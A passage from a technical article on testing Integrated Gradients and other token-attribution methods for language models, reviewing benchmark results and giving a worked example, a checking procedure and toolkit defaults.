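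A good ranking of tokens should have high comprehensiveness (the fall in probability without the top tokens) and low sufficiency (the fall with only the top tokens), but interactions between tokens can make either measure misleading. Suppose an input has two important tokens and only the top one is removed or kept. If they are the redundant words "superb" and "excellent", either word is enough to preserve the output, so comprehensiveness is 0 (the worst result) and sufficiency is 0 (the best). If the output is the product ab, with both tokens equal to 1, removing either token reduces the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1 (the best result) and sufficiency is 1 (the worst). The two tokens matter equally in each example, so no other ranking could have scored better.

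All three measures depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 give the same results as scores of 500, 2 and 1, so a good result doesn't mean that a token with twice the score has twice the effect. Completeness, the main property that distinguishes IG from simpler gradient methods, doesn't directly affect the results.

Removal tests also do not check whether the scores explain the chosen target in particular. Taking "from" out of the dog prompt would probably lower the probabilities of both "barking" and "crying", so a method that ranks "from" first could do well on AOPC without explaining why the model preferred one verb to the other. Measuring the change in the difference between the two logits would test this better.

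### IG and single gradients on six models

Liu and colleagues compared IG with input times gradient, random scores and three methods of their own, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to predict without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the target was the last word of the translation. The researchers removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, then repeated the tests using the embedding of a padding token instead.

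These are the AOPC results for LAMBADA:

| Model | Random, zeros | IG, zeros | Input times gradient, zeros | Random, padding | IG, padding | Input times gradient, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −0.51 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
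| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

IG did better than random scores on every model, so its rankings contain information about what the models use. But it rarely did better than input times gradient, which needs one gradient instead of 20. With zeros, IG was worse in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, equal in two and better in three. Two of those three wins were by 0.01, about one standard error.

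The third win was on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where IG had the best result of any method, at −1.34, compared with −1.20 for the best Jacobian Scope and −1.17 for input times gradient. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3's design might be responsible. Only one in six of its attention layers covers the whole text, and the rest cover only nearby tokens, which could affect gradients from distant German words differently. They did not test this, and IG did not have the same advantage on the smaller Gemma-3 model.

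### How the replacement changes the result

The results for Gemma-3 1B show how much a removal test can depend on what replaces the removed tokens. On LAMBADA, input times gradient was far ahead of IG when the replacements were zeros (−1.56 compared with −0.69), but the two were nearly tied when the replacements were padding (−0.80 and −0.81). Each method's token scores and rankings were the same in both tests, and only the replacement embedding differed.

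Padding also made the test worse at separating good rankings from bad ones on this model. All five attribution methods scored −0.80 or −0.81, while random removal scored −0.63. Zeros may have exaggerated the differences between methods by doing unusual damage at certain positions, or padding may have disrupted the model so much that the choice of tokens mattered less. Either explanation fits the results, so the gap with zeros is weak evidence that IG misses the tokens Gemma-3 1B relies on in ordinary text.

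IG's advantage on translation with Gemma-3 4B also disappeared with padding, where IG scored −0.42 and input times gradient scored −0.43. With padding, the two methods differed by more than 0.01 only on the LLaMA models. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, the gap on LAMBADA was 0.43 with zeros and 0.55 with padding, so this result holds with either replacement.

Neither option is neutral as a replacement or as a baseline. Liu and colleagues avoided tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because these can act as attention sinks. They made an exception for Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text.

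### What the Jacobian Scopes results support

With zeros, the best Jacobian Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and IG beat the best Scope on translation with Gemma-3 4B. With padding, one of the Scopes scored best or tied for best in all 12.

Many of these advantages were small. On translation with LLaMA-3.2 3B, for example, the average difference was 0.029, on a task where the best method scored −0.80. With 1,000 passages, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers also used the same results to choose the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods and then to test them, which slightly favours the Scopes.

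The Scopes for the whole predicted distribution and for the model's confidence do not use the target. Both often did better than methods that explain the target's logit, even though AOPC measures the target's log-probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on most. This is useful for open-ended text, where the user may not know which token to explain. It also supports the concern that AOPC rewards methods for finding tokens that matter to the prediction in general, whatever the target.

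The benchmark tests only one version of IG, which uses 20 steps, a zero baseline and lengths instead of signed sums. Without signs, a token that strongly opposes the correct word can rank near the top, and removing it would raise the log-probability and worsen the AOPC. The benchmark's version of input times gradient also uses lengths, so both methods might do better with signed sums.

### Prompts with a planted answer

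Another way to test attributions is to write a prompt in which only one passage contains the answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and ended the prompt by asking for the password. They used invented names so that the answer could come only from the prompt, checked that the model answered correctly, and scored how much each token contributed to the output "Yin".

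The hit ratio measures the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the password sentence and the final question. A perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100 per cent. The results are averages over tests with the password at different depths, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the text.

They did not test IG. The paper cites Sundararajan and colleagues for input times gradient, but its appendix shows that it uses the usual version with a single gradient. The results therefore concern single-gradient methods and several alternatives:

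- **TokenSHAP** estimates Shapley values from samples.
- **AtMan** reduces the attention to a token and measures the effect.
- **AT2** learns from ablations how much weight to give each attention head.
- **Attention Bias Optimization (ABO)**, the researchers' own method, adds an adjustable number to the attention scores for each token and finds the adjustments that make the target most likely. It penalises large adjustments, so that only the most useful tokens keep them.

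The first two columns of results below are the hit ratios for LLaMA-2 7B, in per cent. Equal scores show what share of the prompt is relevant, which is about 75 tokens at either length. This makes it possible to calculate the last two columns, which compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
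|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 12.20 | 1.68 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Input times gradient put 88 per cent of its score on irrelevant text in the shorter prompt and 98 per cent in the longer one. On the longer prompt, it did slightly worse than scoring all the text equally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse as prompts get longer. In an example from AT2, the misplaced scores fell mostly on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

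Much of the fall in the hit ratio is due to the extra text, though. If a relevant token always scored three times as much as an irrelevant one, the hit ratio would still drop from 20 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 5 per cent at 4,000. AT2 and ABO separated relevant tokens from irrelevant ones slightly better in the longer prompt, although their hit ratios fell by more than half. The gradient methods got worse on LLaMA-2, but not on every model. With input times gradient on Mistral 7B, the average relevant token scored 2.0 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 2.5 times as much at 10,000.

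The hit ratio also relies on the assumption that the unrelated text has no effect on the output. Even though this text contains no information about the password, it can affect the answer's probability, for example by taking attention away from the password sentence. Deleting parts of the text and measuring how the probability changes would test this. Input times gradient can also produce negative scores. The researchers made each method's scores add up to 1 but did not explain how they handled negative scores, which could distort the shares.

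A method with a poor hit ratio can still rank tokens usefully. Zhang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts with multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 79.3 per cent correctly with input times gradient and 81.7 per cent with ABO, compared with 45.5 per cent with equal scores. The methods differed greatly only when very little of the prompt remained. With 95 per cent removed, accuracy was 9.8 per cent with input times gradient and 51.2 per cent with ABO.

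These results suggest that single-gradient scores are good enough to discard much of a long prompt but poor at isolating the few passages that matter most. They do not show how IG would perform, because IG can do better or worse than input times gradient, as it did on LLaMA-3.2 and Gemma-3.

### Finding the decisive example

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, did include IG in a planted-answer test. In-context learning means that a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The researchers wrote prompts in which almost all the examples fitted two rules and only one example showed which rule was correct. In one task, the examples were:

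- "aa" becomes "aaaa"
- "hh" becomes "hhhh"
- "vvv" becomes "vvvvv"

The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The third fits only "add two letters", so the correct answer for "i" is "iii" instead of "ii". A good attribution for that answer should give the third example a high score.

Ye and colleagues used five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that only required looking up a value in the prompt. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. They first fine-tuned the models on each task to make sure that they could use the decisive example, and excluded wrong answers. A method passed the stricter version of the test if the decisive example had the highest score, and the looser version if it was in the top two. The looser version accepts the top two because the model must compare the decisive example with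 at least one other to identify the rule.

Removing each example in turn generally worked best. Ye and colleagues find this unsurprising because the tasks are impossible to solve without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the length of a single gradient often did better than IG. No method was reliable across all the tasks and models, and some often failed even on the simple look-up task. Gradient methods also generally did worse on larger models, which is a concern for anyone applying them to current systems.

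IG was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it explained only the probability of the correct answer, while the other gradient methods and the removal method explained the difference between the correct answer and the answer that the wrong rule would give. In the letter task, every example helps the model learn that the answer should be a row of letters, so every example may raise the probability of the correct answer. Only the decisive example should strongly favour "iii" over "ii", so the difference between the two answers would have been a better target for IG too.

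The researchers added up the token scores within each example, which may also have affected the results. IG's scores can be positive or negative, so they could cancel and leave an important example with a total near zero. This cannot happen with the lengths of gradients, which are never negative.

Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that IG reliably captured how individual examples influenced a model's predictions. Later examples generally received higher scores, which matched the positional bias that other researchers had found without gradients. They also found that prompt format affects how faithful IG is.

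IG's agreement with other methods is evidence in its favour, but two methods could agree that later examples matter more on average and still disagree about which example decided a particular answer. The two studies may differ because a method could track the general influence of examples well but fail to rank first the one that separates two rules. IG's higher scores for later examples also contrast with the high scores for early tokens that Liu and colleagues observed, so IG does not always score early tokens highly in language models.

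### Choosing tokens for steering

Researchers can also test scores by using them. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used IG to steer language models towards more truthful and less toxic answers. Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of 50 examples, take a preferred answer and a worse one. Use IG to attribute the difference between their log-probabilities to the prompt tokens.
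2. Replace the three tokens with the highest positive scores with the baseline, and record how the activation at the last position changes in each layer. Do the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores.
3. Find the main direction of each set of changes across the examples, and subtract the negative tokens' direction from the positive tokens'.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the model's activations during generation, keeping their original length.

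To see whether the choice of tokens mattered, the researchers replaced IG with other ways of picking them. One was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added. The results on Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, were:

| Way of choosing tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
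| Random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, Toxigen tests toxicity, and FaithEval tests whether the model sticks to the text it is given. IG had the best average across the three datasets. It was best on TruthfulQA and Toxigen, while SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. Averaging several gradients therefore seems to help with this task, whether they are taken along a path or from noisy copies of the input.

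The choice of tokens accounts for only part of the benefit of steering. Without steering, the model averaged 50.08 per cent in this comparison. Steering with random tokens added 2.73 points, and steering with the tokens IG chose added 9.67. The paper's main results give a higher Toxigen score for the unsteered model, which would make both gains about a point smaller. The comparison gives no error estimates and leaves out input times gradient and ablation. It also somewhat favours methods that use a baseline, because the researchers built the steering vector by replacing the chosen tokens with a baseline.

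Nguyen and colleagues also tested the signs of the scores, which most removal tests ignore. On TruthfulQA, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favour the preferred answer much more strongly. Removing the tokens with the highest positive scores had the opposite effect. This supports using the sign of an IG score to tell whether a token counts for or against an answer, at least for the few tokens with the largest positive or negative scores.

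*ICE* used IG on smaller encoder models but left it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more because of memory limits. Yet Nguyen and colleagues attributed 50 TruthfulQA examples and built the steering vectors in only about 96 seconds on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They used five steps for the text models. Processing the steps one after another takes longer but needs little more memory than a single gradient. Memory therefore need not rule out IG for a model small enough for ordinary gradient methods.

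### Why the results disagree

The studies that tested IG against single-gradient methods used different versions of it and different tests:

| Study | Target for IG | Token score | Test | Result for IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Logit | Length | Removing top tokens | Usually no better than input times gradient |
| Ye and colleagues | Probability | Sum | Finding the decisive example | Often worse than gradient norm |
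| Nguyen and colleagues | Difference of two log-probabilities | Sum | Accuracy after steering | Better than a plain gradient |

The most favourable result came from the only study in the table that gave IG a contrastive target, one that compares two answers. This fits the argument that a single logit or probability includes effects unrelated to the choice between answers. The target is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because Nguyen and colleagues found that steering was still effective with a single answer as the target.

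A rough approximation of IG could choose better tokens than an accurate one, because it may skip the region near a zero baseline where normalisation makes the gradients very large. With five evenly spaced steps that end at the real input, the first gradient comes from α = 0.2, which may be past that region. The 20 steps in the Jacobian Scopes benchmark start at α = 0.05 and are more likely to include some of it. If skipping this region improved the choice of tokens in the steering experiments, their success would be evidence for averaging a few gradients at moderate strengths rather than for the exact IG scores. Nobody has tested this, and the steering paper does not specify exactly where its steps fall.

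The model matters too, but no study has found a simple rule for predicting where IG will work. In Edin and colleagues' claim-checking tests, IG was close to useless on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model of the same size and found the two methods almost equal on both datasets, and far better than random. The tasks and measures differed, so IG's failure on one task does not mean it will fail on another, even with the same model.

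Size doesn't explain the pattern either. With zeros as the replacement, IG's AOPC on LAMBADA was worse for the 3B LLaMA model than for the 1B (−0.69 versus −1.19), but better for the 4B Gemma model than for the 1B (−1.50 versus −0.69). The models may also differ in how badly removing any important token affects them, so these numbers don't measure attribution quality alone.

An experiment could separate these explanations by computing IG on the same prompts with sums and lengths, with 5, 20 and several hundred steps, and with single and contrastive targets. Testing each version with at least two replacements would show which differences come from the scores and which come from the test. Existing studies changed several of these settings at once.

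## How to check and report an attribution

Existing studies give no rule for predicting where IG will fail, so anyone relying on its scores has to check them on the specific prompt. Most checks take only a few extra runs of the model.

### The procedure

1. Write down the question and the target before looking at any scores. A logit, a probability and a difference between two logits can credit different words, and it is tempting to settle on whichever gives the most sensible-looking result. If the question is why the model chose one answer over another, both answers should appear in the target. Note also which tokens stay fixed along the path.
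2. Choose a baseline that matches the question, and run the model on it. The scores explain only the change from the baseline's output to the real one. If the baseline already produces most of the answer, there is little left to explain.
3. Compute the completeness gap, which is the sum of the scores minus the change in output. Then double the number of steps. A large gap usually means that there are too few steps. Scores that still move after doubling are unreliable even if the gap is small, because errors in different scores can cancel.
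4. Plot each token's integrand against α. For a whole embedding, take the dot product of the gradient at each point with the embedding's change from the baseline. The average hides which part of the path a score came from. Warning signs are a spike near the baseline, where normalisation can inflate the gradients, and large positive and negative parts that cancel.
5. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline. If a token's score changes sign or its rank moves a lot, any conclusion about that token holds only for one comparison.
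6. Remove or replace the top tokens, first singly and then in pairs, along with a few tokens that score near zero. A high-scoring token with no effect may be redundant. If the effect of removing a pair differs from the sum of the two single effects, the tokens interact.
7. Remove the top few tokens together, then remove random sets of the same size. Losing any words can disrupt a prompt, so a large effect means little if random sets do as much damage.
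8. Paraphrase the prompt in ways that keep its meaning and the model's answer. If the credit moves to different words or changes size, the original scores depended on the exact wording.

### An invented example

As an illustration, suppose that a bank uses a language model to sort messages from customers. The prompt asks whether a message is urgent or routine, and the message reads "Stolen card, fraudulent charges today, not minor." The model answers "urgent". A formula stands in for the model here, so that readers can check every number by hand:

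F = 4 × min(1, s + f) + t − 2m + 4nm − 1

F is the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine". The letters s, f, t, n and m are the strengths of "stolen", "fraudulent", "today", "not" and "minor", which run from 0 at a zero baseline to 1 in the real message. The other words have no effect, and the instructions stay fixed. Either "stolen" or "fraudulent" is enough for the full 4 points, and "not" changes the effect of "minor" from −2 to +2, though a real user would not know any of this.

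To explain why the model answered "urgent" instead of "routine", a suitable target is the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit. This difference is 6 for the real message and −1 at the zero baseline, where "routine" has the higher logit, so the scores have to add up to 7.

With evenly spaced steps that end at the real message, IG gives these scores:

| Steps | "stolen" | "fraudulent" | "today" | "not" | "minor" | Sum | Gap |
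|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| Exact integral | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The five-step run passes the completeness check perfectly, although four of its five scores are wrong by 0.4. Two are too low and two are too high, so the errors cancel. Doubling the number of steps reveals the errors, and by 40 steps the scores have nearly settled.

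The plots of the integrand show two more reasons for caution. For "stolen", the integrand is 4 until halfway along the path and 0 after that, so the whole score comes from versions of the message at half strength or weaker. For "minor", the integrand rises steadily from −2 to 2. The word's score falls by half a point in the first half of the path and rises by the same amount in the second, so it ends at 0.

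For a second baseline, the user could write a routine message with the same number of tokens: "Renewed card, ordinary charges later, very minor." Suppose that its new words all have a strength of 0 in the formula. "Minor" appears in both messages, so it stays at full strength along the whole path. The output at this baseline is −3, which leaves a rise of 9 to explain. The exact scores for both baselines, and the effect of removing each word from the original message, are:

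| Word | IG, zero baseline | IG, routine message as baseline | Fall in F when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stolen" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "fraudulent" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "today" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "minor" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"Stolen" has one of the highest scores with the zero baseline, but removing it doesn't change the output. Removing "minor" lowers the output by 2, even though it scores 0. Both baselines give the same score for each of these words, so comparing baselines would not have revealed either problem. With the routine message as the baseline, "minor" was bound to score 0 because the word is the same in both messages.

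Removing words in pairs explains the mismatches. Removing either "stolen" or "fraudulent" alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 4, so the two words are redundant. Removing "not" and "minor" separately lowers the output by amounts that add up to 6, but removing both lowers it by only 2, because the two words work as a phrase.

The three words that score 2 with the zero baseline are "stolen", "fraudulent" and "not". Removing all three lowers the output by 8. Across the ten ways to remove three of the five words, the output falls by 4.2 on average and by 8 at most. So no ranking could do better on this test, even though the individual scores are misleading. Removing the three words with the largest single effects, "not", "minor" and "today", lowers the output by only 3, which is less than the average.

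Finally, suppose the user replaces "not minor" with "serious", which adds 2 points by itself. The output stays at 6, and "serious" scores 2, the same as "not" and "minor" combined. Replacing "fraudulent" with "unfamiliar", a word with no effect in the formula, also leaves the output at 6, but the score of "stolen" doubles from 2 to 4. "Stolen" therefore scored only 2 earlier because the credit was split between it and "fraudulent".

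Each step allows a different conclusion:

| Step | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|
| Target and baseline | The scores divide a 7-point shift towards "urgent", measured from a blank message |
| Doubling the steps | The 40-step scores are close to the exact IG scores |
| Plotting the integrand | The scores of "stolen" and "minor" may not describe how the model responds near the real message |
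| Second baseline | The credit for "not" depends on the comparison |
| Single removals | The model can do without "stolen" in this message, but "minor" affects the output |
| Removals in pairs | The model needs "stolen" or "fraudulent" for 4 of the points |
| Random sets | The three top-scoring words matter a great deal as a group |
| Paraphrases | "Not minor" should get one score as a phrase, and the score of "stolen" depends on its neighbours |

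### Why a correct total and a convincing picture prove little

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. It cannot detect whether the method has divided the total badly among the words. In the bank example, a method that gave all 7 points to "today" would also have no gap. The impossibility theorem established that even exact scores may not show whether a small change to a word raises or lowers the output.

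Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. Bau Lab's course notes recommend comparing two or three independent methods, which can catch coding errors and saturation. For the bank message, though, exact Shapley values are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 0, the same as IG's scores. Both methods divide a total among the words, so their agreement doesn't show what happens when one word is removed.

Researchers often present attributions as a heat map, which colours each word by its score. A heat map of the bank message would highlight "stolen" and "fraudulent", and most readers would find it convincing because they would have picked the same words. But a match with readers' expectations is not evidence that the scores describe the model.

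An attribution can look convincing even when it depends little on what the model learned. In experiments on image models, summarised by Bau Lab, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random ones and computed the attributions again. Guided backpropagation, a method that passes only positive gradients backwards, produced similar-looking pictures for trained and random networks, so its pictures reflected the image and the network's architecture more than anything the network had learned. IG's pictures changed, so it passed the test. Users can run the same check on a language model by computing the scores on a copy with random weights. If the scores change, they depend on the trained weights, but they may still assign importance to the wrong tokens.

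Bau Lab also suggests writing down predictions before computing any scores and asking colleagues to judge the attributions blind. Both are good protection against seeing what one expects. Its checklist also includes comparing attributions with human intuition, which is useful for noticing surprises worth investigating but should not count as a test of the attribution.

All of these checks assume that nobody has tampered with the gradients. However, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that developers can train a model to have misleading gradients.

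### How to word the results

The wording of a result should match the strongest check behind it. For "stolen" in the bank message, this would mean:

| Evidence | What the user may write | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| IG with one baseline | "Relative to a blank message, IG credits 'stolen' with 2 points of the 7-point shift towards 'urgent'." | "The model answered 'urgent' because of 'stolen'." |
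| Agreement between two baselines | "IG credits 'stolen' with 2 points relative to either a blank message or a routine one." | "The model needs the word 'stolen'." |
| Removal or replacement | "Removing 'stolen' had no effect, but removing 'fraudulent' as well lowered the logit difference by 4." | "The model ignores 'stolen' in customers' messages." |

Only the last kind of evidence supports a causal claim, and that claim covers only one message and one way of removing words. A general claim about how "stolen" affects the model's output would require the same test on many messages, including some in which no other word signals fraud.

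The words "important" and "relied on" are ambiguous because they don't specify a test. In the bank message, "stolen" could produce 4 points by itself, but removing it changes nothing, so whether it is important depends on the test. Stating the intervention and the size of the change avoids the ambiguity.

Other people can repeat the analysis only if the report states the exact model, the target, the tokens that stayed fixed, the baseline, the number and placement of the steps, and the completeness gap. It should also state how the user combined the entries of each embedding and what replaced the removed tokens, since both choices have reversed results in published comparisons. Bau Lab recommends including examples where the attribution failed or gave an unexpected answer, which also helps readers judge how often to expect such cases.

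### What the toolkits do by default

Most users compute IG with a library, and the default settings do not always suit a language model. Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch models, defaults to 50 steps and a baseline of zero. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, Captum reports the completeness gap, which it calls the convergence delta, only on request.

Captum also spaces its steps unevenly by default, using Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule is very accurate for smooth functions, but it puts more points near both ends of the path. With 50 steps, the first point is at α ≈ 0.0006, whereas evenly spaced steps would start at 0.02. The default is more likely to sample the region where normalisation makes the gradients very large. Two studies that report 50 steps may have sampled quite different parts of the path if they used different rules.

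A language model's input is a list of token IDs, so users apply a version of IG that works on the output of the embedding layer. If they leave the baseline at its default of zero, Captum uses the embedding of token ID 0, which is an ordinary vector and may belong to a real word or symbol. Users who want a vector of zeros or a meaningful replacement have to supply it.

If IG runs out of memory, Captum's *FAQ* suggests using fewer steps or processing them in smaller batches. Only smaller batches preserve the accuracy of the approximation.

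Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial has the most useful advice on removing words. Its example prompts a model for the interests of Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida. The tokenizer splits "Palm" into two pieces, and removing one would leave a place name that doesn't exist. The tutorial therefore replaces the city and state together, for instance with "Seattle" and "WA". It does the same for the name and pronoun, and averages over several replacements. It also warns that removing one feature at a time can miss redundancy. For example, if a model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, removing either fact alone won't change the prediction.

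The tutorial is less careful with IG, reporting that "lives" is the most important token in the prompt without comparing the token's score with the effect of removing the word. The result may be correct, but it is surprising and should be checked with an intervention.

Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, uses Captum's version of IG but displays the results differently. By default, it takes the length of each token's vector of scores, then rescales the lengths to add up to 1. This removes the signs, and the total no longer reflects the change in output. Users can choose to sum each token's scores instead, and they need the original scores to calculate the gap between the total score and the change in output.

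Inseq's default target is the probability of the next token. Converting logits to probabilities can change the scores, although Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* states that it does not. In the earlier example with "barking" and "crying", "from" received 3 points for the logit and none for the probability. Inseq also offers ready-made targets for comparing two answers. The one in its tutorial subtracts their probabilities, so it can still flatten when the model is nearly certain. Subtracting the logits instead would avoid this.

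In 2024, an Inseq developer told JanAthmer, a GitHub user, that the library used the embedding of the "unknown" token as its baseline and had no option for replacing it. Later versions may differ, so users should check the one they have installed. GPT-2 uses its end-of-text marker as the unknown token, and the model may attend to that marker for reasons unrelated to missing information.

Even teaching material can get these settings wrong. Bau Lab's sample code for Inseq sets `n_steps` to 5, with a comment that this generates five tokens. But in Captum, which performs the calculation, `n_steps` sets the number of points on the path, so the example appears to run IG with only five steps.

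Newer toolkits make attributions easier to test. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for Hugging Face models, has 11 attribution methods and four measures for checking them. The measures include deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore tokens in order of their scores.

### When to skip IG

When the question is about a few known words, changing them and running the model again is simpler than computing an attribution, because it requires no baseline, path or rule for dividing credit. For instance, the user can replace a customer's name with several others and compare the outputs to find out whether the name affects the bank's decision.

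Direct tests also take less compute for short prompts. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists one forward and one backward pass per step for IG, and one forward pass per feature for ablation. A backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes, depending on whether the software also computes gradients for the model's weights. IG with 50 steps therefore takes about as much compute as 100 to 150 forward passes, which is enough to remove every token of a 100-token prompt in turn.

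| Task | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two versions of a prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Remove each of 100 tokens | 101 | 0 |
| Remove every pair among ten chosen tokens | 45 | 0 |
| Remove every pair among 100 tokens | 4,950 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 1 |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| IG with 50 and then 100 steps, for two baselines | 300 | 300 |

The bank's message has five relevant words, so there are only 32 ways to keep or remove them. Running the model on all 32 versions would reveal the redundancy and the negation and take less compute than IG with 20 steps, so IG would be unnecessary for that message.

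IG becomes worthwhile when a prompt is long and the user doesn't know which tokens to test. In a 4,000-token prompt, removing each token in turn takes about 4,000 forward passes, while 50-step IG takes 50 forward and backward passes at any prompt length. The user can then remove the 20 highest-scoring tokens one at a time, which takes 20 runs, and in pairs, which takes 190.

A shortlist of this kind would miss words like "minor", whose score is near zero because opposite effects cancel. Removing whole sentences one at a time can help find them. If a sentence matters despite low scores, it is worth examining word by word. Averaging the absolute value of the integrand over the path can also help. It would give "minor" a value of 1, the same as "today", and needs no extra runs because the gradients are already available.
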